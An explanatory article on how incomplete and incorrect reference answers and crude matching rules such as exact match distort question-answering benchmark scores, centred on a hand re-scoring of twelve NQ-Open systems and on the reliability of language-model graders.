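# How incomplete and incorrect reference answers distort the scoring of question-answering and text-generation systems

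## How a system's answer is scored against a reference answer

Question-answering systems answer questions put in ordinary language. Researchers compare them on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers (called "gold answers" in many papers) that people wrote or selected beforehand and that count as correct. Together, the reference answers form the benchmark's answer key. The system answers every question, and a grader compares each of its answers, called candidate answers, with the reference and decides whether it is correct. The grader can be a few lines of code, a trained model, a language model with written instructions, or a person. The share of candidate answers that the grader accepts is the system's accuracy, the number reported in papers and on leaderboards.

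A system's score depends as much on the grader and the reference answers as on the system, though readers usually take it as a fact about the system alone. The same is true of translation and summarisation, where the reference is a whole sentence or paragraph written by a person.

### Where NQ-Open's questions and answers come from

NQ-Open, a popular benchmark of this kind, grew out of *Natural Questions*, a larger collection that Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues at Google published in 2019. They took real Google queries of eight words or more that several people had typed within a short period. They filtered out most of the queries that were not questions and, from the rest, kept those with a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. An annotator from a pool of about 50 then read the page and marked the passage that held the answer. Where possible, the annotator also marked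 the "short answer", the few words in the passage that answered the question. Each annotation took 80 seconds on average. Most questions had one annotator, but each development and test question had five.

In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) turned Natural Questions into NQ-Open. They kept only the questions with short answers, dropped answers of more than five tokens (a token is roughly a word) and removed the Wikipedia page supplied with each question. A system therefore has to search for the answer or know it already. The test set has 3,610 questions, which come from the original development set because Google kept the official test questions secret. A candidate answer counts as correct if it matches any one of the references.

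Annotators created the reference answers by marking words on a single page that answered the question. Nobody asked them to list every answer that a reasonable person would accept. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how much such annotations vary by collecting 25 for each question in a small sample. The most popular short answer accounted for only 64% of the short-answer annotations. For "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the annotators gave 11 distinct answers, all correct, including "to the lungs", "the lungs" and "lungs".

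Some of the annotations were also wrong. Four experts checked a sample of short answers and judged that 16% had no convincing support in the text. That figure is for single annotations before filtering by Lee and colleagues, so it is not the error rate of NQ-Open. Pooling answers from five annotators makes the list more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include a bad one.

### Exact match, token F1 and containment

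The NQ-Open question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" shows how the common scoring rules work. Its only reference answer is "Peking", but "Jicheng" is also correct. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which re-scored twelve systems by hand, opens with this question because of that missing answer.

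Exact match (EM) gives a candidate 1 if it is identical to any of the references after clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The clean-up puts everything in lower case and deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". "Peking." matches "Peking", and "the lungs" matches "lungs", but "to the lungs" fails because of the "to". On the Beijing question, "Peking" scores 1. "It was known as Peking", "Jicheng" and "Canton" all score 0, although only "Canton", the old name of Guangzhou, is wrong.

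Token F1 gives partial credit. It uses the same clean-up and then treats the candidate and the reference as bags of words, ignoring the order. Precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the candidate. Recall (R) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

"It was known as Peking" has five words and shares one with the reference, so P = 1/5, R = 1 and F1 = 0.33. If a question has several references, the candidate gets its highest F1 against any of them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. These definitions of EM and F1 come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They treat answers as bags of words, so a repeated word counts each time, whereas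 some later papers use sets, where it counts once.

F1 measures the degree of overlap, so using it to mark an answer right or wrong requires a cut-off, and no cut-off works well. The wrong answer "Canton, not Peking", scored against the reference "Peking", has P = 1/3, R = 1 and F1 = 0.50, which is higher than the correct sentence's score. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found similar cases in real systems when they compared F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers. "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against the reference "2 June 1943", a different day, while "Trojans" scored 0 against "the Trojan side", which means the same thing.

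Containment scoring marks a candidate answer correct if the cleaned-up reference appears anywhere in the cleaned-up candidate. If the reference is "Peking", the rule accepts "It was known as Peking", as intended, but it also accepts "Canton, not Peking". It rejects "lungs" if the reference is "to the lungs", because the candidate must contain the whole reference. If the code compares characters instead of whole words, the reference "7" matches "1978".

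### BLEU and ROUGE-L for longer text

Translations and summaries almost never match a reference word for word, so researchers in those fields count overlapping words and phrases. Srivastava and Memon (2024) describe the two standard measures in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, their survey of question-answering benchmarks. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is a precision score. It calculates the share of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the candidate that also occur in the reference, then combines those shares into one number. A very short candidate could score well by including only words likely to be in the reference, so BLEU penalizes candidates shorter than the reference.

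ROUGE-L emphasizes recall. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both the candidate and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. Both BLEU and ROUGE-L are also used in question answering. MS Marco, a benchmark of Bing queries, used ROUGE-L and BLEU with single words (BLEU-1) because human editors had written the reference answers in their own words.

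A one-word reference like "Peking" has no two-word sequences, so only BLEU-1 makes sense for it. With the same clean-up throughout, the Beijing candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Correct? | EM | Token F1 | Containment | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It was known as Peking | yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Jicheng | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
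| Canton | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canton, not Peking | no | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

"Jicheng" and "Canton" get the same scores because all five measures compare an answer's words with the reference, and neither name shares a word with it. The scores therefore don't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

### Three faults behind a wrong score

"It was known as Peking" fails under exact match (EM) because the rule doesn't recognize the listed answer when it is given in more words. A better rule, or a grader that understands English, solves the problem without any change to the answer key.

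"Jicheng" fails because the list is incomplete. It is tempting to treat this as the same problem, since adding a string to the list would rescue either candidate. But consider a person who reads English well and knows nothing of Chinese history. With the reference in hand, that person can pass "It was known as Peking" at once, and has to go and look up "Jicheng". Cleverer comparison of wordings will not supply the missing fact. Either the grader brings its own knowledge or somebody extends the key. (Some benchmarks store each reference as a pattern that covers many wordings, which helps only with the wordings that the pattern's writer thought of.)

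The remaining fault is a wrong reference. If the key listed "Canton" instead of "Beijing", every system that answered "Peking" would be marked wrong, and a system that made the same mistake as the annotator would be marked correct. Kamalloo and colleagues found a real case in NQ-Open, which gives "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is "Mestizos". Even a grader that understood meaning perfectly would mark "Mestizos" wrong, as EM does, if it relied on the key, because the two names mean different things.

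Incomplete lists and wrong references are both key errors, faults in the benchmark itself. So are questions too ambiguous to have one answer.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

Whatever the cause, a grading mistake takes one of two forms. A false rejection is a correct candidate that the grader marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong candidate that it marks correct. Here is an invented case with 100 candidates, 70 of them correct:

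| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | 50 | 20 (false rejections) |
| **Candidate is wrong** | 3 (false acceptances) | 27 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts, here 50 out of 70, or 71%. Specificity is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects, here 27 out of 30, or 90%. The system's true accuracy is 70%, but the grader accepts only 50 correct candidates and 3 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is 53%.

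On the five Beijing candidates, EM accepts one of the three correct answers and rejects both wrong ones, for a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 100%. Containment accepts two of the three correct answers and one of the two wrong ones. Five hand-picked candidates can't establish general rates, but loosening a rule commonly makes it accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. EM's specificity also depends on the reference being correct. When the reference is wrongly given as "K'iche'", EM rejects the correct answer, "Mestizos", and accepts the wrong answer, "K'iche'".

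To fill in such a table, someone has to decide which candidate answers are correct. Usually people do this with a search engine, and they don't always agree. Researchers report their agreement as kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 90% of answers, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.8. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss's kappa also handles more.

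A grader with poor sensitivity might still put systems in the right order, and many uses of a benchmark depend mainly on that order. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With three systems and one pair swapped, it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

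### From copied spans to written sentences

EM is crude but has long been popular, and it made good sense for the task it came from. In SQuAD, a system received a passage and had to select a stretch of it as the answer, and Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easier scoring among the advantages of this design. Annotators had selected the reference answers from the same passage, so candidate and reference shared its spelling and choice of names, and differed mainly in where the selected text started and ended.

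Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance on SQuAD by scoring one person's answer to each question against the other people's answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match (EM) and 86.8% on F1, so nearly a quarter of the human answers failed EM. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words. For example, "monsoon trough" scored against "movement of the monsoon trough" gets 0 on EM and 0.67 on F1. Such scoring errors did little harm in 2016, when the best system in the SQuAD paper scored 40.4% on EM and almost any real improvement would show. They matter much more once systems come close to the human score, because the errors may then be larger than the differences between systems.

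NQ-Open removed the shared passage, so a system could now find its answer on a different page, where the same thing might be spelled or named differently. The systems then changed too. Srivastava and Memon distinguish extractive readers, which predict where in a passage the answer starts and ends, from generative readers, which produce an answer token by token and can go beyond the passage. Large language models can answer without any passage, using what they learned in training.

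A model of this kind tends to write a sentence, while NQ-Open's references have at most five tokens. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of the reference "1995" and the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." This answer scores 0 under EM and 0.25 under token F1. Containment accepts it, but would also accept the sentence if it named the wrong player, and longer answers have more room for false statements. Under EM, two systems that give the same facts can be far apart on the leaderboard because one replies "Peking" and the other "It was known as Peking".

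## Kamalloo and colleagues re-score twelve systems by hand

Researchers knew well before 2023 that EM rejects correct answers. In a 2020 contest between question-answering systems, human raters judged that 13% of the answers matching no reference were definitely correct and another 17% were possibly correct (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*).

Kamalloo and colleagues extended this exercise in a paper for the July 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They included a large language model among the systems and compared several automatic graders with the human verdicts.

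### How they collected the verdicts

They randomly selected 301 of NQ-Open's 3,610 questions and collected answers from twelve systems. Ten search Wikipedia and answer from the passages they find. DPR, the simplest of the ten, copies its answer from a passage. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) writes an answer after reading 100 passages together, and most of the others build on it. In two of these, FiD-KD and EMDR², the part that reads passages also helps train the part that finds them.

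The other two systems use the same language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), with different prompts and no access to Wikipedia. The zero-shot prompt contains only the question, and the few-shot prompt adds 64 questions with their reference answers from NQ-Open's training data.

The twelve systems gave 3,612 answers to the 301 questions, but many were identical, leaving 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two annotators judged every pair. They saw only the question and the answer, not the system's name or whether the answer was a reference. They could use a search engine to check answers like "Jicheng" that no reference covers.

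The annotators disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), for a kappa of 0.73. Many of the disputed questions have no single settled answer. "Latest series of keeping up with the kardashians" depends on the date, "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain" is ambiguous, and "who dies in the lost city of z" requires a list of unstated length. A third annotator judged the 202 disputed pairs, and the majority decided. Kamalloo and colleagues then added the accepted answers to the reference list and scored all twelve systems again.

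### Accuracy before and after

| System | EM (%) | Human judgment (%) | Gain (points) | Rank under EM | Rank under human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 | 11 | 1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 | 1 | 2= |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 22.3 | 4= | 2= |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 18.6 | 2 | 4= |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 12 | 4= |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 70.1 | 20.3 | 6 | 6 |
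| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 69.4 | 18.6 | 4= | 7 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 3 | 8 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 66.5 | 20.0 | 9 | 9 |
| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 65.8 | 17.6 | 7 | 10 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 | 17.0 | 8 | 11 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 | 10 | 12 |

Every system's score rose, by 24 points on average. Of the 1,490 distinct pairs, people accepted 493 (about a third) that EM had rejected. The gains were unequal, so the old scores were not only too low but also unreliable for comparing systems. The ten systems that search Wikipedia gained between 13 and 22 points, while InstructGPT gained 42 in one setting and 59 in the other. Zero-shot InstructGPT went from 38 correct answers to 215. It had been in last place, more than 30 points behind every search-based system, and moved up to a tie for fourth.

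DPR gained the least, perhaps because it copies its answers from Wikipedia pages, as the NQ-Open annotators did. Its correct answers were therefore more likely to match a reference.

### Why 64 examples raised EM by 21 points

The two InstructGPT settings use the same model with the same stored knowledge. Their scores differ by 21.3 points under EM but only 4.4 under human judgment. Most of the EM gap must therefore come from something other than knowledge, most likely the format of the answers.

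Zero-shot InstructGPT tends to write a full statement with supplementary information. The 64 examples in the few-shot prompt show the model that NQ-Open's reference answers are only a few words long, and roughly what form they take, such as a bare year or a surname with or without the first name. EM rewards matching that style as well as getting the fact right. Scores were higher for systems that had seen more of the annotators' style. InstructGPT scored 12.6% with no examples and 33.9% with 64, while the search-based systems, trained on the benchmark's training questions, scored between 45.9% and 53.2%.

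The same pattern had appeared three years earlier with GPT-3, InstructGPT's predecessor. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 14.6% on Natural Questions zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot. They suggested that the questions might differ from GPT-3's training text, and for a similar benchmark, WebQuestions, they also mentioned the style of the answers. They had no human verdicts with which to separate the two explanations. The re-scoring supports the one about style, though on a later model. (The EM figures that Kamalloo and colleagues list for InstructGPT on the full test set are also 14.6 and 29.9, so they appear to be GPT-3's. Only the figures for the 301 questions are safe to use for InstructGPT.)

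A looser matching rule accepts many of the correct answers that EM rejects. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the same version of InstructGPT, also zero-shot, on 3,081 NQ-Open questions. Containment scoring accepted 50.7% of the answers, and human judges accepted 65.1%. The question sets differ, so these figures can't be compared directly with the others, but going from EM's 12.6% to something near 50% requires only a rule that tolerates extra words, with no understanding of meaning.

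Researchers still run into this problem with current models. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade their question-answering tests because token F1 mis-scores long answers.

### How well each grader ranks the systems

Kamalloo and colleagues also scored the answers with three automatic graders. BEM is a small model trained to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The other two are language models, InstructGPT itself and GPT-4. Each receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and judges whether the candidate is correct.

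The table gives Kendall's tau between each grader's ranking and the human ranking. The first column has the published values for all twelve systems. The second has values recomputed from the published accuracies for the ten search-based systems alone.

| Grader | Tau, all twelve systems | Tau, without InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
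| InstructGPT | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The 0.23 for EM mostly reflects one system, InstructGPT. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and EM puts 24 of them in the wrong order. InstructGPT is in 17 of those 24. EM is mediocre at ranking systems that answer in the same short style, and token F1 is fairly good at it. The result therefore gives little reason to discard the older NQ-Open leaderboards, at least where the gaps were large, but a strong reason not to use EM to compare a system trained on the benchmark with a language model that was not.

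The BEM and InstructGPT graders also do much better once InstructGPT's answers are removed, but for a different reason. Both scored zero-shot InstructGPT above few-shot InstructGPT, by 4 and 9 points respectively, whereas people preferred the few-shot answers. GPT-4 scored the two settings equally.

### Long answers with unsupported claims

Kamalloo and colleagues read the 86 zero-shot answers that people had judged wrong and found that 47 contained claims that could not be traced to any source. As graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 answers, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. EM usually makes the opposite mistake and rejects correct answers.

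Together, these counts and each grader's overall score for the zero-shot answers give a rough idea of that grader's sensitivity and specificity. People accepted 215 of the 301 answers.

| Grader | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (at least) | Correct answers accepted (at most) | Sensitivity (at most) | Specificity (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 232 | 30 | 202 | 94% | 65% |
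| BEM | 191 | 18 | 173 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 207 | 9 | 198 | 92% | 90% |

The percentages are upper limits because the graders may also have accepted some of the other 39 wrong answers. Even so, a total can hide many errors because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out. InstructGPT's figure of 77.1% is only 5.7 points above the 71.4% from human judgment, but that difference is the net result of at least 30 wrong answers accepted and at least 13 correct ones rejected. GPT-4's figure also combines both kinds of error, but with fewer wrong answers accepted, it is 2.6 points too low.

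InstructGPT's generous grading of its own answers here is more likely due to their length than to favouritism. The few-shot answers came from the same model, and InstructGPT scored those 8 points below the human figure. A sentence full of names and dates gives a grader more to agree with, and also makes it easier to miss a false detail.

One of Kamalloo and colleagues' examples is less clear than they suggest. Asked "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?", InstructGPT answered Jack Nicholson, with details, and they count this as false because he won in 1976. But the ceremony in March 1976 honored films of 1975, so a grader could reasonably accept the answer if the question might mean the year of the films rather than the year of the ceremony.

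It is also unclear what counted as correct. In a note to their analysis of the missed answers, Kamalloo and colleagues say that they annotated only the part of a long answer that mentions the candidate answer. If they judged correctness the same way, a sentence with the right name but a false detail elsewhere would pass, and the human score for zero-shot InstructGPT would be generous.

A right-or-wrong label does not describe such a sentence well. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, therefore use eight classes, which separate correct answers with accurate extra material from correct answers with false extra material. Their automatic measure scores an exact answer above an invalid one in 98% of comparisons, but it scores an answer with an accurate addition above one with a false addition in only 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

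### The few-shot model's lead is eight questions

Kamalloo and colleagues conclude that few-shot InstructGPT sets a new record on NQ-Open. Human judges marked its answers correct on 228 of 301 questions (75.8%), compared with 220 (73.1%) each for EMDR² and FiD-KD.

A different random sample of questions would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions:

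SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.758 and n = 301, the standard error is 0.025, or 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the few-shot model's accuracy is about 71% to 81%. For EMDR² it is 68% to 78%.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference between the systems, because both answered the same questions. If they tend to miss the same ones, some of the luck in the sample cancels out, and the difference between their scores can vary less than either score does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons of many language models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. Only one of the two systems here is a large language model, but applying the rule anyway gives the 2.7-point lead an interval from about −2 to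 +7.5, with zero well inside it.

A lead of eight questions would be significant at the usual 5% level only if exactly one of the two systems was right on no more than 16 questions, split 12 to 4. On the other 285, the systems would have to be both right or both wrong. That much agreement is very unlikely, because one system answers from memory and the other from Wikipedia passages, and each got more than 70 questions wrong. Few-shot InstructGPT's score is also the highest of twelve, and the top score in a group tends to be partly due to luck.

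The sample's effect shows in the EM scores, which involve no human judgment. Contriever & FiD leads DPR by 7.0 points on the full test set (47.9% to 40.9%) but by 0.6 points on the 301 sampled questions.

So the claim to first place is weak, although few-shot InstructGPT also came first among the newer systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' second test, on older questions from the TREC track. Even its lead of 4.4 points (13 questions) over its own zero-shot setting could be due to chance. The larger findings are safe. The few-shot model beats DPR by 17 points under human judgment, and the jump from 12.6% to 71.4% compares two graders on the same answers, so an easy or hard sample can't explain it. A language model without search did about as well as the best search-based systems of the time, though EM had placed it far below all of them.

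### How far to trust the human verdicts

The paper's own authors did the annotation. They didn't see which system had produced each answer, which removes the most direct source of bias, but a full explanatory sentence was easy to recognise as a language model's because the search-based systems gave short phrases. Nothing suggests that the annotators favoured such answers, but annotators with no stake in the paper's argument would have been better.

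Disagreement between the annotators is also a concern, and it is easier to measure. If they disagreed on few-shot InstructGPT's answers as often as on the rest, the third person's vote decided about 41 of its 301 verdicts, which is five times its lead.

Kamalloo and colleagues describe adding accepted answers to the answer key but mention no removals. A system that gave the faulty reference "K'iche'" for Mexico's largest ethnic group would have kept its point, while one that answered "Mestizos" gained one. No system's score can fall under this procedure, so the human-judged scores are somewhat too high wherever a system had matched a wrong reference. The search-based systems probably benefit more, since they match references far more often.

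The study by Wang and colleagues is a useful check because they also annotated answers themselves but, unlike Kamalloo and colleagues, judged each one against the references. They dropped questions whose answers change over time and those with badly malformed references, but kept references with factual errors and treated them as correct. Zero-shot InstructGPT scored 65.1% in their study, against 71.4% in Kamalloo and colleagues'. Sampling error alone would not often produce a gap of that size, but a stricter standard would. For example, when the reference for where the greasers live in *The Outsiders* is "Tulsa, Oklahoma", a reply that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side counts as wrong, though it is a fair answer.

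The order of systems changes too. Wang and colleagues found a FiD system 3.3 points ahead of zero-shot InstructGPT, whereas Kamalloo and colleagues found one 6.6 points behind. Wang and colleagues used a larger FiD model, so the difference in how answers were judged may not explain all of the reversal. But careful readers can clearly arrive at different figures for "human accuracy". Annotators do agree more easily when they judge against a reference. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 on InstructGPT's answers, compared with 0.73 across all the systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' study, where annotators had to decide what was true.

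### The 2024 follow-up with open models

Kamalloo and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 paper that there appeared to be no substitute for human evaluation. In the conclusion, they took the milder view that a prompted language model could be a reasonable substitute, except that it could not detect unsupported claims in long answers. Both judgments were about the graders they had then. OpenAI withdrew one of them, text-davinci-003, in January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the experiment with the original model, either as a system being scored or as a grader.

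This was part of the motivation for Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*. They wanted a grader that anyone could download and keep unchanged, and they tested three small open models (FLAN-T5-large, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B) on the same 301 questions, answers and human verdicts. To make up for the models' size, they put worked examples in the prompt so that each model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. They had the model do this three times and took the majority verdict.

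Zephyr reached a tau of 0.81 with the human ranking, slightly above the 0.79 of the 2023 version of GPT-4. Without the worked examples and the vote, it reached only 0.64. Mistral reached 0.76 and FLAN-T5 0.73, while two newer OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.91 with worked examples. With twelve systems, reversing one pair changes tau by 0.03, so the gap between Zephyr and these two models equals about three reversed pairs. Zephyr's estimates of the systems' accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, and GPT-4 Turbo's by 2.4.

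The overrating of long answers also seems to have shrunk. InstructGPT, as a grader, had scored zero-shot InstructGPT above the 71.4% it received from human judges, but none of the graders in the 2024 tables did. However, false rejections can offset false acceptances in these total scores, as they did for GPT-4 in 2023, and Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin don't give a new count of unsupported answers accepted. Because they reused the old verdicts, any mistakes in those carry over, and the results don't show how the graders would do on new questions or on the longer answers of later models.

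Their graders also differ in which system they rank first. Zephyr and FLAN-T5 rank few-shot InstructGPT first, as the human annotators did. Mistral ranks zero-shot InstructGPT first, and GPT-4 Turbo ranks EMDR² first by 0.7 points, or two questions.

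## Why correct answers fail to match the reference

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 correct answers that EM had rejected by the reason for the mismatch. About half differ from a reference only in wording. The others are harder to deal with because someone with only the question and the reference often can't tell that the answer is right.

| Class | Share of the 493 | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
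| Semantic equivalence | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | A better matching rule |
| Symbolic equivalence | (see below) | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" | A better matching rule |
| Granularity (level of detail) | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the US flag got its 50th star | A better matching rule, or references at several levels of detail |
| List-style questions | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service", as an example of a US government monopoly | A longer list of references |
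| Ambiguous questions | 14%, with wrong references | "when does the next episode of iZombie air?" | A repaired question |
| Wrong references | included above | "K'iche'" as Mexico's largest ethnic group | A corrected reference |

The most common wording difference, at 11.4% of the 493, is a few extra or missing words, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Another 10.1% are sentences that contain the reference word for word, like the one about Michael Jordan's return in 1995, and 9.3% use another form of a name. The rest include synonyms and differences in punctuation. A few lines of code could match "s-block" with "s block", but "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions" share no words, and only someone who understands the question can see that they agree.

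Length probably causes more than 10.1% of the rejections. Zero-shot InstructGPT alone gave 177 correct answers that EM rejected, many of them full sentences, yet only about 50 of the 493 are classed as sentences that contain the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues looked only at the part of a long answer that states the answer, so they probably counted a sentence with the date July 4, 1960 as a difference in detail, even though EM would have rejected any full sentence.

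The classes are not sharply separated. The symbolic class also includes the pair "1524" and "the 16th century", which looks like a difference in detail. Whether 3.97 is "about 3.99" depends on an unspecified tolerance. The other classes' shares add up to almost 100%, so purely symbolic matches must be rare, unless some answers belong to two classes.

List-style questions are also a mixed group. NQ-Open has six references for "list of strict nature reserve in the Philippines", and somebody could look up the missing ones. Listing every correct answer is not feasible for "Name three cities in Europe", an example from Yotkova and colleagues, because thousands of combinations are correct. For that reason, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, excludes open questions of this kind when it scores responses. The group also includes answers that differ only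 in wording, such as "between 1881 and 1885" and "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885".

### Better graders leave the key errors in place

Of the 493 correct answers that EM rejected, BEM rejects 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. All three accept most of the answers that differ from the reference in wording, number format or level of detail. They do much worse on list-style questions, where BEM still rejects about two thirds of the correct answers (14% of the 493) and InstructGPT and GPT-4 reject about half. All three do barely better than EM on ambiguous questions and on questions whose reference answer is wrong.

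So roughly 50 of GPT-4's 137 false rejections come from list-style questions, and nearly 70 from ambiguous questions and wrong references.

Kamalloo and colleagues chose language models as graders partly because a model's stored knowledge might connect "Jicheng" with Beijing. But their prompt presents the reference as the answer, so a wrong reference can still mislead the grader. A grader that overrules the reference can also be wrong. GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer on "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, although the answer is correct and matches the reference.

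### Human raters in the 2020 EfficientQA contest

The classes extend an analysis from EfficientQA, the 2020 contest between question-answering systems. Google Research's announcement of the contest, *Presenting a Challenge and Workshop in Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, promised human judging because no set of references covers every correct answer. For example, a system asked what type of car a Jeep is could correctly answer "off-road vehicles" or "crossover SUVs".

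Three raters judged each answer. They first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. Then they rated the answer "definitely correct" if it was right under a usual reading of the question, "possibly correct" if it was right under some reading, or "definitely incorrect". An answer needed two of the three votes to receive a rating, and a "definitely correct" vote also counted towards "possibly correct".

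*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* reports gains over EM as relative increases. Its eight systems gained 18% to 32%, or 23.5% on average, when only definitely correct answers counted. Kamalloo and colleagues cite this average as 23%, which is easy to confuse with their own average gain of 24 percentage points. In points, the EfficientQA gain was only about 10, or 21 if possibly correct answers also count. The ten search-based systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' study gained 18 points on average, which is between these figures. This is probably because the study's annotators had to answer yes or no and accepted many answers that EfficientQA's raters would have called possibly correct.

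Human judging also changed the result in the track for systems under 500 MiB, where NAVER's entry was 1.4 points behind the leader under EM but 2.8 points ahead under human judgment.

The organisers examined a sample of 50 questions to see why correct answers had not matched the reference. Among definitely correct answers, 60% of the questions had an answer with the same meaning as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE". Another 20% of the questions referred ambiguously to a person, thing or event, 14% had an answer at a different level of detail, and 6% were open-ended. One question had a wrong reference, which gave 1965 as the year Universal Studios became a theme park, while the systems had answered 1964.

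The 6% for open-ended questions is far below the 20.6% that Kamalloo and colleagues later found for list-style questions. Their category is broader, and they also counted distinct answers rather than questions. If twelve systems give eight different correct answers to an open-ended question, and none is among the reference answers, that question counts eight times.

For possibly correct answers, by contrast, only 22% of the questions had an answer that meant the same as the reference. In 20% it was unclear what kind of answer was expected, and in 18% the answer depended on when someone asked. One question was when the character Naruto found out about Jiraiya's death. The reference was an episode title, "Somber News", and a system gave the date the episode aired.

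The raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61% of the time (a kappa of 0.23). All three called "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could mean a team, a player or anyone including coaches. But each gave a different rating to "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct answer for teams. Two of them rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings.

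This mattered less for comparing systems. The organisers rescored the systems on the 51.5% of questions that no rater had called ambiguous and that had enough valid references. They describe the ranking as unchanged, but in their figures one of the 28 pairs of systems swapped places. Those two systems were less than a point apart in both rankings.

### AmbigQA rewrites the question once for each answer

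Evaluators can also repair the question instead of rating answers as "possibly correct". For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 NQ-Open questions. When annotators found several, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November 2001). A system has to find all the answers and write the matching questions, and it loses credit for both missing and wrong answers.

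The annotators found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Often the ambiguity appears only after some research. For example, "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" has two answers because two football players have that name, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5.

The share of NQ-Open questions found to be ambiguous, reported as over half, depends on how hard annotators look. It was 47% for training questions, which each had one annotator and no second check. Two annotators working separately on the same development question often found different sets of answers (their average F1 against each other was 60.8%), so a third person reviewed and combined their work.

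These shares are also much higher than the 14% of EM's false rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues attribute to ambiguous questions and wrong references combined. A system loses a point on an ambiguous question only if it picks an interpretation that the references don't cover.

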